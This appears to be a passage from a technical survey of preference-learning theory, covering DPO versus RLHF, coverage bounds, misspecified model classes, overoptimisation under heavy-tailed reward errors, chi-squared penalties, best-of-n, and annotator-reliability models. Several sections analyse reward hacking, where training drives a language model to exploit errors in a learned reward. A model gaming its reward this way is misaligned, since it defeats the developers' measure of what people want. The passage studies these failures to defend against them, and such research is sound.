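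Covering the features is a much weaker requirement, but it is enough for Zhu and colleagues because they treat a whole response as one decision. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes a problem with H successive decisions that needs at least about (d/2)^H samples even when the data cover all d features. With ten features and ten decisions, that is nearly 10 million samples.

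*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to compare DPO, which trains only on stored responses, with RLHF methods that sample new responses from the current policy. In this comparison, the learned reward model scores the new responses without any further human labels, and training uses them to measure the KL divergence.

They prove that if the reference policy fails to cover all policies, some policy scores minus infinity on the penalised objective even though its implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. Suppose the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ each half the time and never produces y₃. Both y₁ and y₂ have a true utility of 0, λ is 1, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for each. Their probabilities are then 0.5·e^(−0.1), or about 0.45 each. The remaining 10% or so goes to y₃, which makes the KL divergence infinite.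 A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite. If the reference probability of y₃ were 10^(−20), the divergence would be about 4, but about 10% of the policy's answers would still be y₃, which no annotator had seen.

This proof shows that accuracy on the data cannot rule out a bad policy, but it does not show that DPO produces one. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO could return the policy in the proof.

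Song and colleagues also prove that if the reference policy covers all policies with constant C, DPO's loss is of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the reward on responses from the reference policy. RLHF needs less coverage because its KL penalty limits how far the trained policy can move. If every learned reward lies between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/λ, since beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. The reference policy therefore only has to cover policies within that distance, and the constant for those is never larger than C and can be much smaller.

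The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies a response's probability by at most e^(2R/λ), but this limit is about 163,000 for R = 3 and λ = 0.5. If a bound multiplies the reward error by this factor, an error of 0.03 allows a loss of almost 5,000, ignoring constants, although the rewards span a range of only 6. The theorem is a good reason to expect fresh sampling to help, but a developer can't use it to predict how good a particular model will be.

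Their experiments are consistent with this reading. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with an added KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses. The penalty reduced the model's divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%, but PPO still did better.

Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty isn't strong enough for RLHF to succeed when the reference policy covers only the best policy. A rare response can become much more common while the KL divergence stays small. A chi-squared penalty would punish that increase more heavily. They leave a proof to future work.

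### When the model class is wrong

The results so far assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* and ask which method does better with unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy class represent the best policy? | Result |
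|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy, and RLHF can fall short |
| No | No | Either can do better |

In the second row, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best available policy, whereas DPO can only learn rewards that correspond to some available policy. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy, does not always match RLHF here. In the last row, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the two model classes have exactly the same limitations, and online DPO can outperform both.

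Gopalan and colleagues give an example of the second row in which DPO makes a model worse than it was before training. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy produces them equally often. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, so DPO fits those, which requires λθ = 1. At λ = 1, the probability of the second response, which is the best, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. RLHF with the correct reward would choose θ close to −1, which raises that probability to 66% and the average reward to 1.42.

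The comparisons are unlimited and involve no disagreement about values. DPO still fails because, like a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, it makes a weighted projection, here onto the rewards its policy class can express. If most comparisons had been between the first two responses, DPO would have moved in the right direction.

The reference policy in this example also covers every policy, with C = 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that such coverage is not enough for DPO. This is compatible with the theorem of Song and colleagues, which assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. No available policy has an accurate implicit reward here, so the theorem's guarantee is very weak. Coverage prevents errors from growing as the policy moves away from the reference policy, but it can't correct errors that the model class makes unavoidable.

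Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an adjustable reward offset, restricted to changes that would not alter the RLHF solution. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 39% with AuxDPO, 27% with DPO and 25% before training. This is encouraging, but exam questions have right answers, so they test only indirectly whether a method learns preferences.

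A policy with billions of parameters is far more flexible than one with a single θ, and nobody knows how closely real training resembles this example. Shi and colleagues give a reason to think that a policy is harder to represent than a reward model. A policy generates a response one token at a time, so choosing the first token well requires accounting for everything the reference policy might write next, while a reward model scores the finished response.

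The same observation underlies their result for limited data. Suppose only k of the d features affect the reward. An estimator restricted to k features can reduce the mean squared reward error to about k·log d/n. In a task with two-token responses, DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d², because accounting for the second token makes the policy depend on nearly all the features.

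The practical gain is less clear. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features may be enough. With LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features, k is about 170 to 310 and k·log d is between 1,400 and 2,600, so the advantage is a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. Finding the right k features by exhaustive search is also impractical. Their bound for a practical estimator is √(k·log d/n), which is larger than d/n in the range where they prove DPO's limit. The advantage also requires a method that looks for a sparse reward, which ordinary reward modelling doesn't do.

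In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000. These reward models had no sparsity constraint, so the experiments support the specific rate less strongly than the general claim that rewards are easier to learn than policies.

### Features that mislead

The linear guarantees also assume that the developer knows the right features. In an example from Song and colleagues, these features let DPO succeed on a response that annotators never saw. Responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy produces them equally often.

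Suppose annotators compare only y₁ and y₂, and the fitted reward is 1 higher for y₂ than for y₁. Linearity then implies that the fitted reward for y₃ is 1 higher than for y₂. At λ = 1, the trained policy produces y₃ 67% of the time, up from 33%, while the probabilities of both labelled responses fall. If y₃ is the best response, training has extrapolated correctly.

But if the true utilities are 0, 1 and −1, annotators would give the same labels and training would return the same policy. Average utility would fall from 0 to −0.42. Pessimism helps little, because the comparisons vary along the only direction in which these features differ. With enough comparisons, the confidence region becomes narrow and the reward of y₃ looks almost as certain as that of y₂. The confidence region measures sampling error, but the error here comes from the assumption that links y₃ to the other two responses.

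Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed only to simplify the theory, so their main guarantee applies to the last layer of a network and assumes that the other layers already represent everything that matters to people.

### Faster rates and new labels

Several recent papers prove that the loss can shrink much faster than the 1/√n of Zhu and colleagues. The KL penalty explains how. As the first section's formula for the penalised objective implies, the loss of the trained policy π̂ is exactly λ·KL(π̂‖π_u). For small reward errors this is approximately

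Var(r − u)/(2λ),

where the variance is over responses from the best policy π_u. The loss is thus proportional to the squared error. The squared error shrinks like 1/n, so halving the loss takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a rate of this kind without pessimism. The result covers general preferences as well as Bradley–Terry ones, which is useful because pooled data from several groups can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and proves that expected loss falls exponentially in n for a fixed class of models when the data come from the reference policy. It measures loss at temperature zero, where a policy always returns its top response, so errors in the reward add no loss as long as the top response is right.

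These rates don't contradict the earlier failure, in which annotators compared c only once however large the dataset grew. If the data come from the reference policy, a fixed share of the comparisons involves c, so the mistake eventually disappears as the dataset grows, but this may take a lot of data. The exponential bound contains constants that depend on the model class, and a response with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in the thousands of comparisons that developers usually collect.

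*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a worst-case limit for all purely offline methods, including DPO, that depends on coverage and the number of features. Collecting new labels as the policy changes gets around such limits. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) also motivates this by arguing that the stored comparisons and the reference policy restrict what offline training can achieve.

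When new labels can be collected, uncertainty about a response is a reason to try it. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) therefore uses an optimistic objective, which favours responses that the data cover poorly. With a linear reward and one new comparison per round, the total loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average loss per round is about ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. Collecting k comparisons per round tightens the bound by a further factor of √k. However, the model has to show people uncertain responses, some of which will be bad, and this is less of a problem for paid annotators than for users.

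### Other prompts, other people and later preferences

A shift in prompts is the easiest of the other three to fit into this theory. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the data, the mean squared reward error is at most ten times as large, provided the distribution of responses to each prompt stays the same. Under the linear model, even a new prompt is harmless if its responses differ along well-measured features. Both arguments fail when prompts cover a new subject on which the comparisons provide no information, or when the features miss what people care about. Developers who know how the prompts will change can reweight the comparisons to match.

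A change in the people served is different because it changes the target reward. Suppose the users' weight on the second feature is 0.2 higher than the annotators'. A policy that moves three units along that feature has a reward error of 0.6 for those users, the same size as the sampling error in the earlier example. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would reduce the sampling error to 0.06 but leave the error from the difference between annotators and users at 0.6. A confidence region built from the annotators' labels doesn't account for this second error, so a pessimistic method can have a narrow confidence region and still be wrong about the users' reward. None of the guarantees in this section covers that case without a further assumption about how much the two groups can differ.

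Drifting preferences pose the same problem within one group. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) models each label as coming from the weights that applied when the annotator gave it, and adapts DPO by discounting older comparisons exponentially. Discounting reduces the bias from outdated labels but increases the variance of the estimate. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons a month, each with near-even odds, and the weight on a feature with variance 1 rises by 0.01 every month.

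| Weight kept after each month | Equivalent number of comparisons | Standard error | Lag behind current preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19,000 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 0.037 | 0.01 |

Faster discounting is better here, although it discards most of the data. For a feature with variance 0.01, the standard errors would be ten times larger and slower discounting would be better. No single discount suits every feature, and choosing one requires an estimate of how fast preferences are changing, which cannot be made from a dataset without dates. Discounting also tracks only changes that already appear in the labels, so it does not help a model trained once and used for a year with changes during that year.

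## Theory: when optimising an imperfect reward is safe

The learned reward has some error no matter how many comparisons a developer collects. Whether optimising it still raises true utility depends on how large the errors can get and which responses have them, though in the simplest case it always does.

Suppose the true utility u and the error r − u in the learned reward r are independent and standard normal across the reference policy's responses to a prompt. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and r has a standard deviation of √2, so the response that best-of-100 selects has an expected learned reward of 3.55. Half the variance of r comes from u, so the response's expected true utility is half of its expected learned reward.

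| n | Expected learned reward | Expected true utility | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.21 |

As more responses are sampled, the gap between learned reward and true utility keeps growing, but true utility never falls. A growing gap is therefore not enough to show overoptimisation, which requires true utility to stall or fall. Larger errors make true utility rise more slowly but do not reverse the gains. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, best-of-100 gives a learned reward of 7.93 and a true utility of 0.79.

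Training with a KL penalty works similarly here. The exact solution raises the average utility and the average error by 1/λ each, at a KL divergence of 1/λ². A divergence of 3.6 therefore gives a true utility of 1.90, slightly more than best-of-100.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty's protection against reward errors can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

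Suppose every error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger value t with probability 1/t³. Raising the share of responses with errors above a high threshold t to 10/t increases the overall average error by about 15, whatever the threshold, because those responses have an average error of 1.5t. The KL divergence is roughly the new share, 10/t, times the logarithm of the factor by which the share grew, 10t². As t increases, the share shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence approaches zero.

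| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | Rise in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

With a standard normal error, the same rise would require a KL divergence of 112.5. If heavy-tailed errors are unrelated to utility, the responses with very large errors are no better than the rest, so the learned reward rises greatly while true utility does not change. Kwa and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Because the reward depends only on the finished response, a policy can multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor.

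This proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the first section's formula for the trained policy does not apply, because Z(x) is infinite at every λ and the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think that the reward and the KL divergence would then most likely both grow without limit, and that true utility might too. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did. Once the reward is very high, making the rare errors more extreme raises it more than keeping ordinary responses good does. A bounded reward prevents the problem, but clipping can distort training if very large differences in reward are real.

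Heavy-tailed errors also undermine selection by score. Suppose utility is standard normal, the errors follow the distribution above, and a developer keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold.

| Share of responses kept | Average true utility, heavy-tailed error | Average true utility, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.1% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001% | 0.03 | 3.5 |

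Mild selection works equally well whether errors are normal or heavy-tailed, so a developer who tested only mild selection would not notice a problem. A very high score usually means that utility and error are both fairly high if errors are normal, but that the error is enormous if they are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as selection strengthens, average utility returns to its starting value with heavy-tailed errors and grows without limit with normal ones, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails.

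### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but a trained policy would rarely start from such strings. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

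This is some evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models, which are small by current standards. But the tests measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

Light tails aren't enough for safety either. The proof that true utility keeps rising also assumes that errors are independent of utility. In a counterexample from the paper, utility is standard normal, responses with utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. However, a very high score almost always comes from a middling response with a large error, so average utility levels off at 1 as selection gets stricter. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but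 selection still favours the better responses within the middling group.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experiments find overoptimisation even though the reward models they examined look light-tailed.

### Why chi-squared divergence controls error

A different penalty gives a guarantee without any assumption about tails or independence. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward over the reference policy's responses. The average error under any other policy π is the reference policy's average of |r − u| times the ratio π/π_ref, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

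E_π|r − u| ≤ ε·√C_π, where C_π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

C_π is a milder version of the previous section's coverage constant that uses the average ratio instead of the largest. The chi-squared divergence of π from the reference policy is C_π − 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to responses that are rare under the reference policy but common under π.

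Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the trained policy produces it 1% of the time, a ratio of 10,000. The KL divergence is only 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is 100. If the reward model overrates this response by 100 and is exact everywhere else, ε is 0.1, but the policy's average learned reward is too high by 1. The bound on this error is 0.1 × √101, or about 1.005, which is almost exact.

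Limiting KL divergence offers some protection when the reward model's errors are bounded. If the errors span a range of R, the average error can rise by at most R·√(KL/2). This bound doesn't depend on ε, so a more accurate reward model doesn't tighten it.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared bound to build a training method with the kind of guarantee that Song and colleagues had left to future work. The main idea is to subtract λC_π from the expected reward. The trained policy's overrating is at most ε√C_π, so after the penalty at most ε√C_π − λC_π remains. That difference never exceeds ε²/(4λ), however far the policy moves, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. Adding the terms for a comparison policy π*, with coverage C*, bounds the loss in true utility by

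ε√C* + λC* + ε²/(4λ),

which equals 2ε√C* at the best λ. (The exact theorem has larger constants, partly because comparisons identify only differences in reward.) With ε = 0.1 and C* = 4, the bound is 0.4. Like the previous section's pessimistic guarantee, it requires coverage of the comparison policy alone.

The method changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The logarithm keeps every response's probability above zero, which the derivation requires. If rewards range from 0 to R, training can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/λ, compared with e^(R/λ) under a KL penalty. At R = 1 and λ = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

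In an example from the paper, the reference policy produces response a half the time, b and c once in 2,000 responses each, and d the rest of the time. Response a has a utility of 0.5, b has 1, and c and d have 0. The developer knows all this except which of b and c has a utility of 1. In about 14% of datasets of 1,000 comparisons, neither b nor c appears, and the fitted reward may then wrongly favour c over b. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at λ = 0.05 produces c 96% of the time, while the policy under the combined penalty produces c 0.5% of the time and a nearly always. A larger λ makes the KL penalty safer but also makes the policy produce d more often, so its loss relative to always answering a never falls below about 0.03, compared with about 0.003 under the combined penalty.

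Huang, Zhan and colleagues also tried the method on summarising Reddit posts, with a model of 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as judge. At the usual settings, the method won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, which is no real difference. With a tenth of the usual penalty, the method won 50.6% and DPO won 14.7%. The benefit so far is mostly protection against a badly chosen λ or too much training. That protection is incomplete, since the method's win rate fell to 48.0% after four passes through the data at the usual penalty.

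The theorem is of little use for predicting how good a given model will be. Its bound contains a factor that grows as e^(2R), because widening an already large reward gap barely changes people's choices, which makes the gap's size hard to estimate. With rewards between 0 and 3, it would take more than 10 million comparisons to bring the bound below 1, even on favourable assumptions about everything else. The theorem also assumes that a single Bradley–Terry reward exists. For general preferences, which can contain cycles, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee. Data that cover the Nash policy well aren't enough, because checking that a policy performs well against every opponent also requires data about the opponents.

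### Rewards that correlate with utility

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a weaker assumption, that the learned reward and true utility have a correlation ρ > 0 over the reference policy's responses. It defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the learned reward leaves true utility below the reference policy's level. This is a stricter criterion than overoptimisation, since a policy can be optimised past the peak in true utility and still be better than the reference policy.

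Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages. The learned reward is then ρ times utility plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with utility. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, no policy can raise the average remainder by more than the square root of its chi-squared divergence, χ². Solving for utility gives their main bound:

gain in utility ≥ (1/ρ)·[gain in learned reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

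If the right-hand side is positive, true utility has improved. In the opening example with normal errors, ρ is 0.71, and best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The bound then guarantees best-of-4 a gain of 0.32, while the actual gain is 0.73. From n = 13 onwards the guaranteed gain is negative, although true utility keeps rising with n. The bound is cautious because it must hold for every possible remainder, including those that would ruin the policy.

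Using the bound also requires estimating ρ, which means measuring true utility on some of the reference policy's responses. A modest sample could easily miss rare, enormous errors, and the estimate of ρ would then be too high. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a guaranteed improvement is hard to obtain in general, so their result is better suited to detecting safe progress than to guaranteeing it.

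The theory of Laidlaw and colleagues matters more for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can stay close to the reference policy's choices by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising changes in the distribution of situations the policy reaches can guarantee an improvement in such settings, whereas almost no penalty on individual choices can. For a single response to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty coincide, and the choice between chi-squared and KL seems less important. When a stronger reward model was used to measure true utility, the best chi-squared penalty scored 16.9 and the best KL penalty 16.8, compared with 16.4 for the reference policy and 9.2 with no penalty.

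### Imitation as a safeguard

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, implement pessimism differently. They look for the policy that does best under an unfavourable reward, one that fits the comparisons reasonably well but scores that policy's responses low relative to some baseline responses. Under regularity conditions, the policy and the reward can be chosen in either order, so one can solve for the policy first and express the reward through it, as DPO does. The penalty on the reward then becomes the loss from training a model to imitate the baseline responses. The method is therefore DPO plus a supervised imitation term, which several developers had already been using without this justification.

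A single comparison shows what the imitation term does. Suppose responses a, b and c have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and an annotator has preferred a to b. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever b has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between a and c, so the trained policy could produce c half the time. Imitating the preferred response moves c's probability to a. Changing λ could not do this, because λ only rescales the effect of each comparison in DPO.

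Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the theoretical version has a loss of order C²·√(N/n), where C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, N the complexity of the reward class, and n the number of comparisons. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues point out that the existing guarantees need a convex policy class, in which any mixture of two available policies is also available. Neural networks don't satisfy this, so the proof doesn't cover the models that people train. They also prove that without convexity, DPO with an imitation term can fail on the four-response problem above, though the term may still help in practice.

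### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-n needs no training, so its theory depends less on what a policy class can represent. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a maths problem are correct. The reward model scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, except that 1% of all answers are wrong but score slightly above 1. Its mean squared error is about 0.01. Best-of-n succeeds when the sample contains a correct answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.94^n.

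| n | 1 | 10 | 35 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 5% | 37% | 59% | 36% | 0.7% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this pattern is general. Best-of-n can do as well as any method if n is well chosen and no response is much more probable under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. It gets worse once n passes a threshold. If the ratio of these two probabilities is small only on average (a small C*), best-of-n can do worse than the best method even at the best n.

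They also prove a lower bound on the loss of any method that works from samples and an imperfect reward model. For some problems with error ε and coverage C* of at least 16, the loss is at least ε√C*/4. The simplified upper bound for the chi-squared penalty was 2ε√C*, so no method can improve on that bound by more than a factor of eight in the worst case.

Best-of-n does badly in the maths example because it uses only the ranking of the scores, so an overrated answer wins even if its score is only slightly higher. The alternative from Huang, Block and colleagues samples responses and accepts or rejects them at random to imitate a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the size of the scores. With a suitable λ, this would raise the probability of correct and overrated answers almost equally and eliminate the rest. The success rate would be about 83%, and taking more samples wouldn't reduce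 it. In the paper's test on school maths problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell with n, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. A developer using the new method has to choose λ instead of guessing the right n.

*Soft* best-of-n also uses the size of the scores, picking one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses this version using an earlier theorem, which shows that the KL divergence from the ideal KL-penalised policy to soft best-of-n is at most log(1 + C/n), where C is the average ratio for the ideal policy. In the first section's three-response example, C is 1.75 at λ = 1, so 100 samples bring the divergence below 0.02. As λ approaches zero, C approaches one over the reference probability of the top-scoring responses, so reproducing the policy may take millions of samples if those responses are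 rare. In both cases, soft best-of-n approximates what RLHF would have done with the same reward, including any mistakes the reward causes.

### Why accuracy alone guarantees so little

No penalty would be needed if the proxy were what Skalse and colleagues call unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering expected true reward. In a 2022 result that Laidlaw and colleagues discuss, they found that a useful proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

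Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can give a higher reward to a worse policy. Suppose three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that gives the first and third responses equally often has an average learned reward of 1 and an average utility of 1.5. A policy that gives the second response 90% of the time and the third 10% has a higher average learned reward, 1.1, but a lower average utility, 1.2. Full optimisation would still end at the third response, the best one. Unhackability is therefore a stricter condition than a developer needs, because it covers every pair of policies, including many that training would never visit.

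A learned reward with low error on the training distribution can still lead to a poor policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) proves that a sufficiently small error guarantees a small loss, but that for any fixed level of error there are data distributions under which the loss is large. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty. Suppose a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a utility of −1 and a learned reward of 1.38, while every other response has 0 for both. The root-mean-square error is only 0.0024, yet with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the trained policy gives the bad response half the time.

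### Testing the finished policy

All of these guarantees use data about one policy to predict how another will turn out. A developer can instead train the policy by any method, then have annotators compare its responses with the reference policy's on m fresh prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true win rate is no more than √(log 20/(2m)) below the observed one. For m = 1,000, that margin is 3.9 percentage points, so an observed win rate of 56% implies a true one above 52% at this confidence level. The calculation makes no assumption about coverage, tails, independence or the model class.

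Chittepu and colleagues (2025) build a test of this kind into training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They learn separate models of helpfulness and harm, then maximise helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on expected harm. The trained model passes a final test only if an upper confidence bound on its expected harm is within the actual limit. They prove that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is no higher than a level the developer sets in advance. However, when the harm scores in such a test come from a learned model, the guarantee covers only predicted harm, and the test can't detect that model's errors on the new policy's responses. Fresh human labels avoid this problem but cost more.

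A limit on average harm can also allow rare disasters. If 3,000 tested responses contain no serious failure, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which could still mean thousands of failures a day for a popular assistant. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million labels.

The labels have to be new as well. A developer who tests 20 policies on the same 1,000 prompts and releases the winner needs a margin of 5.5 points to keep the same confidence. One who trains further on the test results loses the guarantee. Even a valid guarantee holds only for prompts and annotators like those sampled. A win rate, like other pooled comparisons, doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another.

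## Tests of methods that model differences between annotators

A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can model how people differ instead of averaging over them. Methods range from adding one parameter per annotator to fitting a separate reward function for each group. Most tests measure how well the fitted model predicts held-out labels, and a few also use it to train a policy or choose responses. Accurate label prediction is weak evidence that a model will do well in those uses.

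### Reliability

The simplest method gives annotator j a reliability β_j and assumes that

P(j prefers y to y') = σ(β_j·[r(x, y) − r(x, y')]).

One model assumes that all annotators share the same reward function, and that annotators with a larger β_j follow it more consistently. If one response has a reward higher by 1, an annotator with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and one with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. A label from the first annotator carries about 20 times as much information about the difference in reward, and maximum likelihood weights it accordingly.

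The shared reward is a strong assumption because it can make a group with different values look like bad annotators. In the earlier 80/20 example, the model can fit the minority only with a negative β, and each minority vote for b then increases the estimated advantage of a. If β has to be positive, the minority's estimated reliability falls to zero and their votes have no effect.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models an annotator's reliability as a weighted sum of characteristics such as age and familiarity with language models. The method assigns the same reliability to people with the same characteristics, so it needs few labels from each person.

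Fitting a model that estimates annotators' reliability along with the reward is harder than ordinary reward modelling, because choices depend on the product of reliability and reward gap. A reliability of 1 with a gap of 2 predicts the same choices as a reliability of 2 with a gap of 1, but the midpoint, 1.5 and 1.5, has a product of 2.25 and fits worse. The problem is therefore non-convex, and an algorithm that improves the fit step by step can get stuck. Fixing one coefficient sets the scale but does not make the problem convex. However, fitting either the reliability or the reward parameters is a convex problem when the other set is held fixed, so Liu and colleagues alternate small steps on the two. They prove that the squared error falls to order 1/n if the algorithm starts close enough to the truth and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly.

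They also derive confidence intervals for rewards. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons and five parameters, the 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values about 95% of the time, and the intervals for rewards did so 92% to 95% of the time. The application to real data was far larger, with 42,306 pairs from PRISM, 2,048 text features and 38 characteristics. The estimated reliability of people aged 55 to 64 was 0.283 higher than that of a baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289.

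Such intervals are implausibly narrow. The theory treats comparisons as independent, but PRISM's 1,500 participants contributed about 28 pairs each, several of them from the same set of scores. Even 42,306 independent comparisons could not give an interval narrower than ±0.014 if reliabilities are near 1, and the paper's interval for gender is ±0.004. (Reliabilities would have to be below about 0.25 to allow that.)

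The intervals for reward gaps, by contrast, are too wide. Liu and colleagues compared two open chat models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts and counted a tie whenever the interval for the gap included zero. Zephyr's wins exceeded its losses by only 6. Their formula treats the errors in the two rewards as independent because different models wrote the answers, but both rewards use the same estimated weights, so the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval would be about a third as wide, and some of the ties would become wins or losses.

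Another test used the intervals to choose responses. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated 128 responses to each of the 805 prompts. Best-of-n sampling then selected either the response with the highest estimated reward or, in the pessimistic version, the one with the highest lower confidence bound. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, provided the gold reward.

| Rule | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 60 | n = 80 | n = 128 |
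|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 253.0 | 294.7 | 276.2 | 258.9 | 244.3 |
| Highest lower bound | 254.7 | 299.8 | 281.9 | 261.6 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better at every n, by 0.7% to 2.2%. It also did better in 12 of 15 comparisons where both rules included another penalty. The paper reports no uncertainty for these differences, and all the comparisons use the same prompts, so they are not independent. Both rules' scores fell by about 50 points between n = 40 and n = 128, which suggests that sampling error in the weights explains little of the drop. The experiment compares two ways of using one reward model, so it does not show whether modelling reliability improved the model.

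### Personal rewards and clusters

If people want different things, the reward itself has to vary between them. Lee and colleagues write a person's reward as vᵀΘφ(x, y), where v lists the person's characteristics and Θ holds a weight for every combination of characteristic and text feature. With 38 characteristics and 2,048 features, Θ has 77,824 entries, more than the number of pairs in the PRISM test. They therefore assume that Θ has low rank, meaning that people differ along only a few dimensions. With two dimensions, Θ has only 4,168 free parameters. One can fit Θ as the product of two thin matrices, but this again makes the problem non-convex.

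This model gives two people with the same characteristics the same reward, so it captures only the differences that those characteristics predict. In PRISM, demographics are only weakly linked to rating habits, which is a reason to test whether v helps before collecting it.

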